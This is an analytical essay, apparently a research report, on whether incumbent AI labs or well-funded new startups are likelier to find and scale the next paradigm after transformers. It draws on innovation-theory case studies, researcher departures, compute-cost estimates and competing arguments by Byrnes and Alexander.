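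OpenAI already led in language models when it found this method, so nobody unseated an incumbent. Google's lag is the one that belongs in the comparison. Google had an experimental reasoning model out by December 2024 and caught up with OpenAI in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, about six months after o1's preview. DeepSeek, which few people had counted among the leaders, caught up two months earlier.

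### State-space models

A transformer's attention layer looks back over every earlier token, so each new token costs more as the text grows. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each token x it updates the summary s and produces an output y:

s(new) = A × s(old) + B × x

y = C × s(new)

A, B and C are tables of numbers set in training. The ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But a summary of fixed size has to discard some information, which is a problem because a model may need to copy exactly a phone number it read much earlier.

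The work began at universities. In 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford introduced a strong version called S4, which did very well on tests with long sequences but less well on language. In December 2023, Gu, by then at Carnegie Mellon, and Tri Dao of Princeton published Mamba, in which B, C and the speed of forgetting depend on the current token, which lets the model keep some information and discard the rest. A Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

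Most developers stayed with attention because it recalls exact details and years of work had gone into chips and software that run it quickly. Those who tried Mamba's approach usually combined it with attention. The Israeli company AI21 released Jamba in March 2024, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. In February 2024, Google DeepMind had described Griffin, which combined a related kind of running summary with attention over nearby text. It also described a version without attention that beat Mamba's published results. DeepMind had published a forerunner in spring 2023. The leading labs no longer describe the layers inside their largest models, so outsiders can't tell how far the idea has spread there.

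This was a modular change in Henderson and Clark's sense, and Google coped with it well.

### Are the lags shrinking?

| Shift | Pioneer, and start of the clock | Established organisation that drew level | Lag (months) | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in speech | Toronto, December 2009 | Microsoft, August 2011 | 20 | Bringing in the Toronto students |
| Deep learning in vision | Toronto, October 2012 | Oxford, September 2014 | 23 | Adopting the published method |
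| Large language models | OpenAI (GPT-3), May 2020 | DeepMind, December 2021 | 18 | Training a larger model of its own |
| Chatbots | OpenAI (ChatGPT), November 2022 | Google, February 2024 to March 2025 | 14 to 28 | Merged laboratories, chips, rehired staff |
| State-space models | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton (Mamba), December 2023 | Google DeepMind, February 2024 | 3 | Related research already under way |
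| Reasoning models | OpenAI (o1), September 2024 | Google, March 2025 | 6 | Its own reinforcement learning |

The two most recent of the six lags are also the two shortest. If the lags had fallen in random order, that would happen one time in fifteen. The result is mildly interesting, but less so than those odds suggest, because I chose the test after seeing the pattern.

The trend also depends on which start dates are used. S4 was ahead on long sequences in late 2021, and DeepMind's researchers matched it on those tests in March 2023. Counting from S4 makes the gap sixteen months instead of three, and leaves reasoning models as the only clearly faster case. Other start dates are equally open to dispute. If the reasoning shift is dated from Google's 2022 paper, Google was the pioneer and OpenAI caught up.

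A laboratory that already trains language models can add a new layer or a new stage of reinforcement learning to its existing work. Responding to ChatGPT was a different kind of change, because Google had to release an unreliable product to the public and accept the embarrassment, and that took longest by the strict date. There has been only one shift of that kind, so nobody can say whether companies have become quicker at making them. Six months is the more useful precedent if continual learning arrives as an extra training stage, but Google's two years after ChatGPT are more useful if it means a separate, changing model for every customer.

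Like the histories of older industries, the table includes only changes that succeeded, so it can't show how often the leading labs will miss something that matters. In 2017 Hinton proposed capsule networks, a new way of arranging the units in a vision system. Most labs ignored them and lost nothing by it. AI researchers propose far more methods than the field adopts, so an established lab that ignores one is usually right.

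The table also leaves out companies that caught up later or never did, because it measures only the time until the first established organisation caught up. Microsoft dealt with the language-model shift mainly by paying OpenAI. A leading lab that expects to catch up within six months of the next shift is assuming that it will recover as Google did.

The lags were also short because rivals could see what to copy. Toronto, Google and DeepSeek published their methods. OpenAI published much less about ChatGPT and o1, but anyone could use them, and DeepSeek needed only to know that o1's method worked and roughly how. If a company found a new method and used it without publishing a paper or releasing a product, its rivals would have no reason to start work on it.

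## What the leading labs fund, and what their researchers leave to pursue

A leading lab won't have to catch up on the next method if it is already working on it. Several well-known researchers think the labs are doing too little of this work and have left to do it themselves. But the labs have published more work on alternatives than this criticism suggests, and in 2026 OpenAI's existing method began to improve faster.

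### Jerry Tworek's account of OpenAI

Jerry Tworek worked at OpenAI for nearly seven years and ran the team behind its reasoning models. When he left in January 2026, he told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In a podcast interview that The Decoder covered later, he said risky fundamental research no longer had a place at a company that prioritized metrics such as user growth. He thought the other leading labs were no different. He said they were all refining the same transformer, and that most users couldn't tell their best models apart.

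Some of this matches Henderson and Clark's account of how firms miss a new design. Tworek described teams with fixed responsibilities and an organisation chart that determines which research is possible, so work that crosses teams is hard to start. GCA's engineers had the same trouble with the stepper. Continual learning would be hard for such a company because it requires people from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the harness to redesign their parts together.

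Tworek's account of what OpenAI pays attention to fits Henderson and Clark's information filters less well. Those filters work unnoticed, whereas Tworek blamed competition and the cost of chips. He said that the labs have to look strong all the time to keep their users and justify what they spend on chips. An idea that would score badly for a year or two has little chance there. This is closer to Christensen and Bower's disk-drive makers, whose engineers had developed the small drive but whose budgets went to other products.

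Habit is also a factor. Tworek estimates that the industry committed to the transformer about six years before he spoke and has been scaling it since. He accepts that scaling works and that the transformer can still improve, but he finds new architectures more interesting.

Henderson and Clark's account has no counterpart to the role of pay. Tworek called salaries in AI "pretty crazy" and thought that researchers who earn so much avoid projects that might fail because they could lose their jobs. Around that time, OpenAI reportedly dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, which The Decoder suggested might make people bolder. The change would also make it cheaper for new employees to leave.

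Tworek was about to found a competitor, and his investors and recruits would want to hear that OpenAI couldn't do the same work. His own career is evidence against his claim, since OpenAI gave his team the people and chips to develop o1 before anyone knew it would succeed. He could answer that OpenAI had about 30 employees when he joined and is a very different company now. His testimony is decent evidence that one lab makes unconventional research hard to fund, but weak evidence that the lab can't recognise a good idea, because nothing in it suggests that OpenAI's managers were unaware of continual learning.

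Another former OpenAI leader, Bob McGrew, who led research there, thinks no new idea is needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an interview that Sequoia Capital published as *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining ran into diminishing returns. If many people at the labs share the view in that headline, they have little reason to devote chips to alternatives. But McGrew had left OpenAI by then, and Sequoia has invested in AI companies.

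### World models at AMI Labs

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, four months after it started (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). AMI Labs is betting on world models, systems that learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to their own actions.

A video generator also predicts what comes next, but it has to fill in every pixel. LeCun thinks this wastes most of the effort, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a driver has no need to know. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a summary of the scene instead. In a version that includes actions, training lowers this quantity:

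loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

Here x is what the system sees now, a is an action, and y is what it sees afterwards. The encoder E turns a scene into a list of numbers. The predictor P uses the list for x and the action to predict the list for y. The bars stand for the distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

The encoder could easily make every prediction perfect by giving every scene the same list, but the lists would then contain no information about the scenes. One remedy is to produce the target list with E′, a copy of the encoder that changes slowly and that the training step doesn't adjust directly. In practice this usually keeps the lists informative, though researchers are still looking for a remedy with a firmer theory behind it.

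To act, the system starts with a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions, and chooses the sequence whose predicted list ends up closest to the goal's. It carries out the first step, looks again and replans.

Much of the evidence for the approach predates the company. In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta described V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, picking up and moving unfamiliar objects with a success rate of roughly 65% to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving objects on a table is a long way from what ChatGPT does. Meta funded this research for years, and LeCun, the researcher most attached to it, still left.

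### Learning from experience at Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised about $1.1 billion in the spring of 2026. Silver and Rich Sutton set out the thinking behind it in a 2025 essay, arguing that systems trained on human writing will have trouble going beyond what people already know, and that the next systems should learn mainly from their own long streams of experience.

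The core of this is old. A program keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is, and corrects it whenever it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning. It makes a move and reaches a position it rates at 70%. It has received no reward yet, so r is 0. With a step size α of 0.1, it raises its estimate of the earlier position to 52%. Over millions of games, these small corrections carry information from the final result back to the opening moves, and nobody has to show the program examples of good play.

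Chess has exact rules, a clear winner and as many games as the computer can play, while most of life has none of these. DeepMind moved partly beyond games with AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by practising on huge numbers of formal proofs that software could check. But AlphaProof also contained a language model pretrained on human writing. The main technical uncertainty about Silver's approach is probably how far it can get without any human writing to start from.

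### The other new labs

Tworek's company, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms meant to go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures meant to scale better than transformers. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, it also aims to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting with its own research. Small teams with capable agents would do work that used to need a whole organisation. The launch included no results by which to judge these aims.

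Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. By the following spring it had raised about $3 billion, with no product and hardly any public description of its method. The best clue to that method is a November 2025 interview in which he said the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He described a model that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first when he complained about the second. He had ideas about the cause but preferred not to discuss them.

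The Decoder groups these companies with Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer runs, and says they all believe progress depends on fundamentally new approaches. This oversimplifies, because the first product from Thinking Machines was a service for adjusting existing language models, which is well within the current paradigm.

Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for almost 27 years, founded Discovery Loop in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, a former co-lead of Gemini. On December 2 the company, which had 43 employees, announced $1.2 billion in funding. It plans to have AI agents propose experiments, run thousands of them at once, study the results and try again, instead of committing to a particular successor to the transformer. It will start with its own machine-learning algorithms, then move on to chips, drugs and materials.

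| New lab | Founder, and earlier employer | Funding | Main bet | Likely kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | LeCun, Meta | $1.03 billion | Predicting summaries of a scene | Radical, though it still uses familiar network layers |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver, Google DeepMind | About $1.1 billion | Learning from the system's own experience | Between architectural and radical |
| Core Automation | Tworek, OpenAI | None announced at launch | New learning algorithms and architectures | Radical if the algorithms succeed |
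| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, OpenAI | About $3 billion | Better generalisation, by undisclosed means | Unknown |
| Discovery Loop | Dean and colleagues, Google | $1.2 billion | Automated search for methods | Any |

The companies are less independent than they appear in the table. LeCun has invested in Discovery Loop, and Vinyals has joined LeCun's venture fund. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Discovery Loop and Safe Superintelligence.

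In *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, 刘 (2026) reports for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that a Stanford audience asked Dean what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside. He spoke first about focus, since everyone at a small company can work on one thing. He added that a small team with enough money can now rent the computing power that only companies like Google used to have. He did not criticise Google. Alphabet's chief executive reportedly met the founders several times to persuade them to stay. When they left anyway, Google invested in the company and agreed to supply it with cloud computing.

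Google is a minority investor in Discovery Loop, so its former employees there are less likely to take it by surprise. Google will probably hear about a breakthrough before OpenAI does, though its stake doesn't automatically give it the right to copy one.

### What the leading labs are working on themselves

Demis Hassabis estimates about even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, and his company's published work is at least consistent with that. In August 2025 Google DeepMind showed Genie 3, a world model that turns a written description into a scene a person can move around in for a few minutes, generating each frame as the person moves.

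Google's researchers have also worked on continual learning. Their Titans design puts a small memory network inside a larger model. The memory adjusts its own weights as it processes text, and adjusts them more when a passage is surprising. In November 2025 some of the same researchers described Nested Learning, in which parts of a model learn at different speeds, so that new knowledge is less likely to overwrite old knowledge. Tworek thinks the field has to solve this problem, and Google researchers were publishing on it before he resigned.

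A lab can publish research on a subject without backing it, as Google did with the transformer. Genie also differs from LeCun's approach, since it generates the pixels that he thinks a system should ignore. If he is right, Genie has the right name, "world model", but the wrong design, as Kasper's proximity aligner did.

OpenAI's clearest move is hiring Noam Shazeer, after Tworek had left, which is good evidence that it wants new network designs. But a lab that hires a co-inventor of the transformer is most likely to get better layers, which would usually be a modular innovation. Anthropic publishes a lot about safety and interpretability and very little about how it trains its models. Tworek admired its focus and its strong execution with less computing power than its rivals, but a company that was ignoring everything else would also be focused.

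The leading labs have enough money to fund unfashionable ideas. Outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on computing for research at about $5 billion in 2024, most of it for experiments rather than the final training of released models. Five percent of that would have been $250 million, about a fifth of everything Discovery Loop has raised. No one outside OpenAI knows what share it spent on unfashionable ideas.

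### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The strongest evidence that the labs can find new methods themselves is the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain say began in February 2026. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token is e^(−L), where L is the loss. This probability rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one. Under standard scaling laws, the fall in loss should have slowed, because each further cut needs a larger multiple of computing power.

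Something other than size therefore seems to have improved. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up OpenAI's research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied its accumulated improvements together, and trained larger models with computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known internally as Spud, from around March, as two years of research arriving at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2, long enough for another big training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat".

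The older part of the curve supports gw's reading. Don't Worry About the Vase describes it as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and some of that flatness was deliberate. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI chose to focus on the later stages of training on a smaller model. A lab that neglects pretraining for a while and then returns to it will show a sharp bend in its curve without having discovered anything remarkable.

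There are also doubts about the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss is an average per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 50 and the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.50 per token. If the new tokenizer cuts it into 90, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.56. An uncorrected change like that could hide real progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain a steeper fall that began two years later.

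Broader measures of capability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers put forward on December 5 to explain this. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a gain in predicting text needn't produce an equal gain on tests where a model can write at length. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but loss levels can't be compared across companies that use different data and tokenizers.

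Even read generously, the figures cover one part of the existing paradigm. Earlier progress in pretraining seems to have been mostly incremental. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every pairing of one year's public training recipe and one year's public text, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, which is tiny by the labs' standards, and they scored the models on fairly easy tests. Some design changes may only help in much larger runs. Still, choosing better text is incremental innovation, which incumbents are good at.

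The improvement in pretraining may even make the labs more likely to miss the next paradigm. When pretraining results were barely improving, an untested idea that needed chips faced little competition. Now it has to compete with a method that is improving faster than it has in years. A sensible research manager would move chips to pretraining, and would probably be right to, just as the makers of optical lithography machines were right for decades to keep developing that technology.

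### Searching for new methods with AI

Pachocki expects AI to do more than gw's account requires. According to Lorica's summary, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If AI can search through possible methods efficiently enough, a lab's blind spots might matter less, because the lab could try ideas its own staff find unpromising.

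Automated search has already produced results at Google. In May 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, software scores each version, and the next round starts from the best ones. It made one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Later that year a DeepMind team that included Silver published a reinforcement learning rule found by a computer, which trained many agents in many environments and kept adjusting the rule to improve their scores. The rule beat those designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. This went further than tuning because the rule was a new idea for one component.

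OpenAI's use of agents has grown quickly. In September its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level research planning made up very little of the work researchers delegated, and people still chose the priorities. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in one of the informal updates in METR's *Notes*, argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

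Agents that work on projects chosen by people will mostly speed up work in directions those people already believe in. Quoc Le, Dean's co-founder, has admitted that today's models are not very good at proposing ideas that are both new and worth trying. Discovery Loop's first ideas will therefore come from people and AI together, according to 刘.

Trying unfashionable ideas makes more economic sense if experiments become cheaper. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of working. A lab that tries five has about a 5% chance of finding a good one, and a lab that tries fifty has about a 40% chance. But agents save researchers' time, not chips, and chips are usually the scarcer resource at a lab.

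An automated search also needs a score to optimize. AlphaEvolve used running times, and the reinforcement learning search used points in video games. A search that scored every candidate on today's language-model tests would reject a system that learns in use, for the same reason that a human evaluator might. Small trials can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 operations and by 4 times at 10^25. A search through thousands of small runs would rank that technique near the bottom. A leading lab can afford to repeat the test at a larger scale if someone there thinks it worthwhile.

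A pacing agreement that limited pretraining could change the labs' incentives. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that, under such a limit, the labs might use the time to find better ways to train. The limit would free chips for exploration at every lab that accepted it, which could bring the next paradigm sooner and make a leading lab more likely to find it.

### The conditions that favour incumbents

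Applied to the leading labs in December 2026, the conditions drawn from the industry studies give a mixed picture.

| Condition | Position of the leading labs | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The new technology uses skills they already have | True of new layers and new stages of reinforcement learning, less so of learning without human text | Incumbent, for most of the bets |
| It needs skills they can't hire or borrow | Researchers change employers easily, in both directions | Incumbent, weakly |
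| Familiar parts work together in a new way | True of continual learning, and Tworek describes separate teams | Entrant |
| Customers need something only they own | They have large user bases, but new labs can rent computing power | Incumbent, weakly |
| They expect the old technology to become obsolete | Hassabis gives even odds that ideas are missing, while pretraining keeps improving | Unclear |
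| Old investments become a burden | Depends on how much computing the new method needs | Unclear |
| Many newcomers try different approaches | Several well-funded labs are doing so | Entrant |

The third row deserves the most weight, because it is where the photolithography firms lost despite having money, skill and early warning. Its evidence is also the weakest, since it rests largely on what Tworek said about one company. Google's merger of its two laboratories in 2023 suggests that a lab can rearrange its teams when it feels threatened, but it doesn't show that a lab would do so for a method that isn't yet an obvious threat.

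The second row could change quickly. If very few people besides LeCun, Silver and Sutskever understand their methods, the labs won't be able to replace them by hiring others. But if their former colleagues know most of what they know, the labs have lost less than it might appear from the researchers' fame. That seems more likely for Silver, given his long career at DeepMind.

### What outsiders can't observe

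Three kinds of private information would do more to settle the matter than any interview. One is how each lab divides its computing power. A lab could publish a dozen papers on continual learning that together used a thousandth of its chips, or publish none and devote a quarter of its chips to the subject.

Unpublished work also makes it hard to tell what the labs are pursuing, since the more promising an alternative looks, the less likely they are to write about it. Google's papers on continual learning may be a small part of a large programme, or they may be public because Google doesn't think they are worth hiding. OpenAI revealed its loss figures only after deciding that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help the figures would give competitors. That reasoning is unlikely to extend to a promising new algorithm.

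It is hard to tell why researchers leave, even when they explain themselves. They may go because their employer blocked their research, because they wanted to work on one thing, or because investors offered them a fortune, and one person can have all of these reasons. In August, Discovery Loop was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $10 billion, days after its founders had left Google. Interviews with those who leave also give a one-sided picture, because researchers whose unusual ideas received staff and computing power have little reason to resign and aren't allowed to discuss the work publicly.

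## Whether a small outsider could find and build a new paradigm first

A researcher who leaves a leading lab to pursue an unfashionable idea loses access to most of the lab's chips. This may matter little while they are looking for a new method, but a great deal when they build it at full scale.

### The cost of finding a method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used to develop the techniques behind two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models, such as new kinds of network layer and ways of spreading training across many chips. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper.

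Google's researchers used about 4×10^19 FLOP for the transformer, on one machine with eight GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI computing. Among the innovations whose total computation could be measured, only three used less. Another nine used almost none because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, and researchers could check them without training a model.

Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible with limited computing power. About half would have been possible on a single server with eight H100s, the data-centre chips Nvidia introduced in 2022. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. The chip figure is less reliable because he could find the hardware used for only 23 of the innovations. Most of those that needed more than eight H100s were techniques for training on very large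 numbers of chips, which an outsider with a small-scale method would not need.

But excluding innovations that used almost no compute, spending on a typical innovation nearly doubled each year. The compute used for each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Any of the new labs with a billion dollars could pay for that, but a few friends could not. Researchers also tend to use whatever chips they have, so some of the growth may come from bigger budgets rather than harder problems.

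The largest gap in these figures is failed ideas, because Barnett could count only the experiments in published papers, and researchers seldom publish what didn't work. If there were a hundred failures for each success, all using the same amount of compute, the search for the transformer would have taken about 4×10^21 FLOP, which is still small. Under the same assumption, a search at the 2028 median would take 10^26 FLOP, as much as training a leading model in 2025. Barnett also left out later tests at larger scale, reinforcement learning, and anything that closed labs have kept secret.

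### Who found the techniques

Barnett's appendix classes 29 of the 36 innovations as the work of companies and seven as the work of universities. Grouping the company papers by their authors' employers gives this count:

| Source | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Nvidia | 3 |
| Microsoft | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 |
| Other companies and mixed teams | 5 |
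| Universities | 7 |

Today's three leading labs account for eight of the 36. Small groups produced few of the other 28, which include work from large companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Meta and DeepSeek were more likely to use and cite their own work, which inflates their counts. Anthropic has none, probably because it publishes little about training.

Universities did best when experiments needed little compute. Six of their seven innovations used less than 10^21 FLOP. Of the eight innovations from 2024, seven came from Meta and DeepSeek and one from a university. Seven of the eight used more than 6×10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times what the transformer needed.

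This evidence is less discouraging for outsiders than it looks, because nearly everything on the list refines an existing design. Refinements to a mature design bring small gains that take a large experiment to detect, but a small experiment can detect the advantage of a new design that is several times better.

### The cost of building at full strength

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* whether better algorithms help large and small developers equally. They measured an algorithm by the compute it saves. A new design has a gain of three if the old one needs three times as much compute to reach the same pretraining loss. Their old design was the LSTM, which language researchers relied on before the transformer. It reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

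Researchers took a small modern transformer and undid improvements one at a time, such as the way it encodes each token's position. Most of these improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so multiplying them gave a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency advantage over an LSTM, while the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The improvements made since 2017 helped about as much at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a factor of about 77. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, even an early-style transformer had an estimated 352-fold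 advantage over the LSTM.

The reason is that the two losses fall at different rates. Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the old design's distance from the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute, and the new design's shrinks in proportion to C^(−β). The new design's gain is then

gain ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.07 and β is 0.10, which are invented values, the gain grows as C^0.3, so a thousand times more compute makes it about eight times larger.

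The other large change came in 2022, when DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text, a mistake that mattered more as training runs grew. Correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and the smaller improvements together gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied by the transformer's 352, these make a total gain of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the transformer and DeepMind's correction account for 88% of the total.

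Both of those changes came from Google's laboratories. The transformer took little compute to find, but Barnett estimates that DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP on the experiments behind its correction. A small group could not have made that discovery in 2022 and would have had little use for it.

The 352 figure is an extrapolation, since GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the two designs' rates by 25% in either direction.

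If this pattern continues, a method that improves with scale will most benefit whoever has the most chips. An outsider could also abandon the method because a small experiment didn't show its value, as in Davidson's hypothetical example. The transformer was well ahead even at 10^15 FLOP, so a small experiment would have shown its value, but the same may not be true of its successor.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, concludes from the same study that larger experiments make scale-dependent algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by enough for someone to spot it. Some later improvements may behave the same way, such as mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a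 constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites estimates of 7 and 20 times in larger runs. A leading lab with poor judgement and many chips might therefore find a method that a brilliant outsider with few chips would miss.

An outsider who found something as good as the transformer with the same eight chips would still need far more compute for a full-size training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 million times larger than the transformer's published experiments, which took about 4×10^19 FLOP. At full speed, Google's eight-chip machine would need about five and a half days for those experiments and about 37,000 years for the full-size run. With 100,000 H100s, the full-size run would take about 12 days at peak speed, and longer in practice. Even if the transformer's unpublished experiments took a hundred times as much compute as the published ones, the full-size run would be 25,000 times larger.

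Once one developer has reached a given level of ability, an outsider can reach it later with far less compute, though this helps the outsider come second rather than first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, estimates that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how one reads the data. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 5×10^24 a year later.

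Data is another obstacle. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of the supposed progress in algorithms comes from better training data, though he relies on experience and gives no detailed evidence. Patel and Han's small experiments suggest the same. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on material written by experts. An outsider would have to compete with that if its method learned from human text, but not if the method learned mainly from its own experience.

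### Byrnes's case for a small team

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the next paradigm will need neither the chips nor the data. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that the human brain is proof that this core exists. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer of about 100 million similar units, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but with this brain design people invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors had evolved for.

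He thinks one consumer gaming GPU could probably run a human-level system at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He expects the training to take less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was about 2×10^25 FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. This is roughly consistent, since ten H100s at peak speed would take about three weeks to perform 2×10^22 operations, a thousandth of GPT-4's total.

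In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what such a system needs. He starts from an existing estimate of that computation and lowers it somewhat. He also argues that the brain's learned information comes to no more than about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes), even though the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons. That much information would fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. The estimate depends on his view of which computations in the brain matter, and nobody can check that view against a working system.

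He also thinks that once a brain-like system can do something impressive that language models can't, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring out almost anything. A company the size of Discovery Loop, with 43 employees, could do 30 person-years of work in about eight months. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models, has millions of person-years of research for the same stage.

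Byrnes attributes the difference to imitation. Copying human writing makes a language model useful quickly, but like Silver and Sutton, he expects such a model to struggle to go further. A system that learns without copying must start from nothing, so most of the difficulty comes before its results impress anyone. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far past it.

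Byrnes argues that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered. People sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, and a large reward doesn't make a hard problem easy. The Riemann hypothesis, his example of a hard problem, was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

A proof arrived in November 2026, with the help of AI. The long wait supports his point that a prize can go unclaimed for decades. But AI's role in the proof is awkward for another part of his argument, in which language models remain research tools, like programming software, and don't find the new paradigm themselves. If they can help settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer since 1859, they might help find a learning algorithm too. That would favour the leading labs, which have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on.

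### Alexander's case for the leading labs

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the next paradigm could come as early as the late 2020s, and he expects the leading labs to build it. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies have now built the data centres. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly train a system the size of a human brain.

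Alexander thinks the labs don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion in which they try the proposals they "already have lying around" and scale up whatever works.

Google's slowness with the transformer and its later recovery both fit this account. But the claim that labs won't pursue alternatives early is too strong, since Google DeepMind has published work on world models and continual learning. Catching up in "a few months" also seems optimistic, because Google took more than a year to match ChatGPT.

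His account also depends on the labs choosing the right proposal and then building it well. Kasper failed to choose the right design even though it had Canon's machine to examine, and GCA failed to build its design well. Scaling a new method could be just as hard for a lab whose software, chips and teams were all developed around the transformer.

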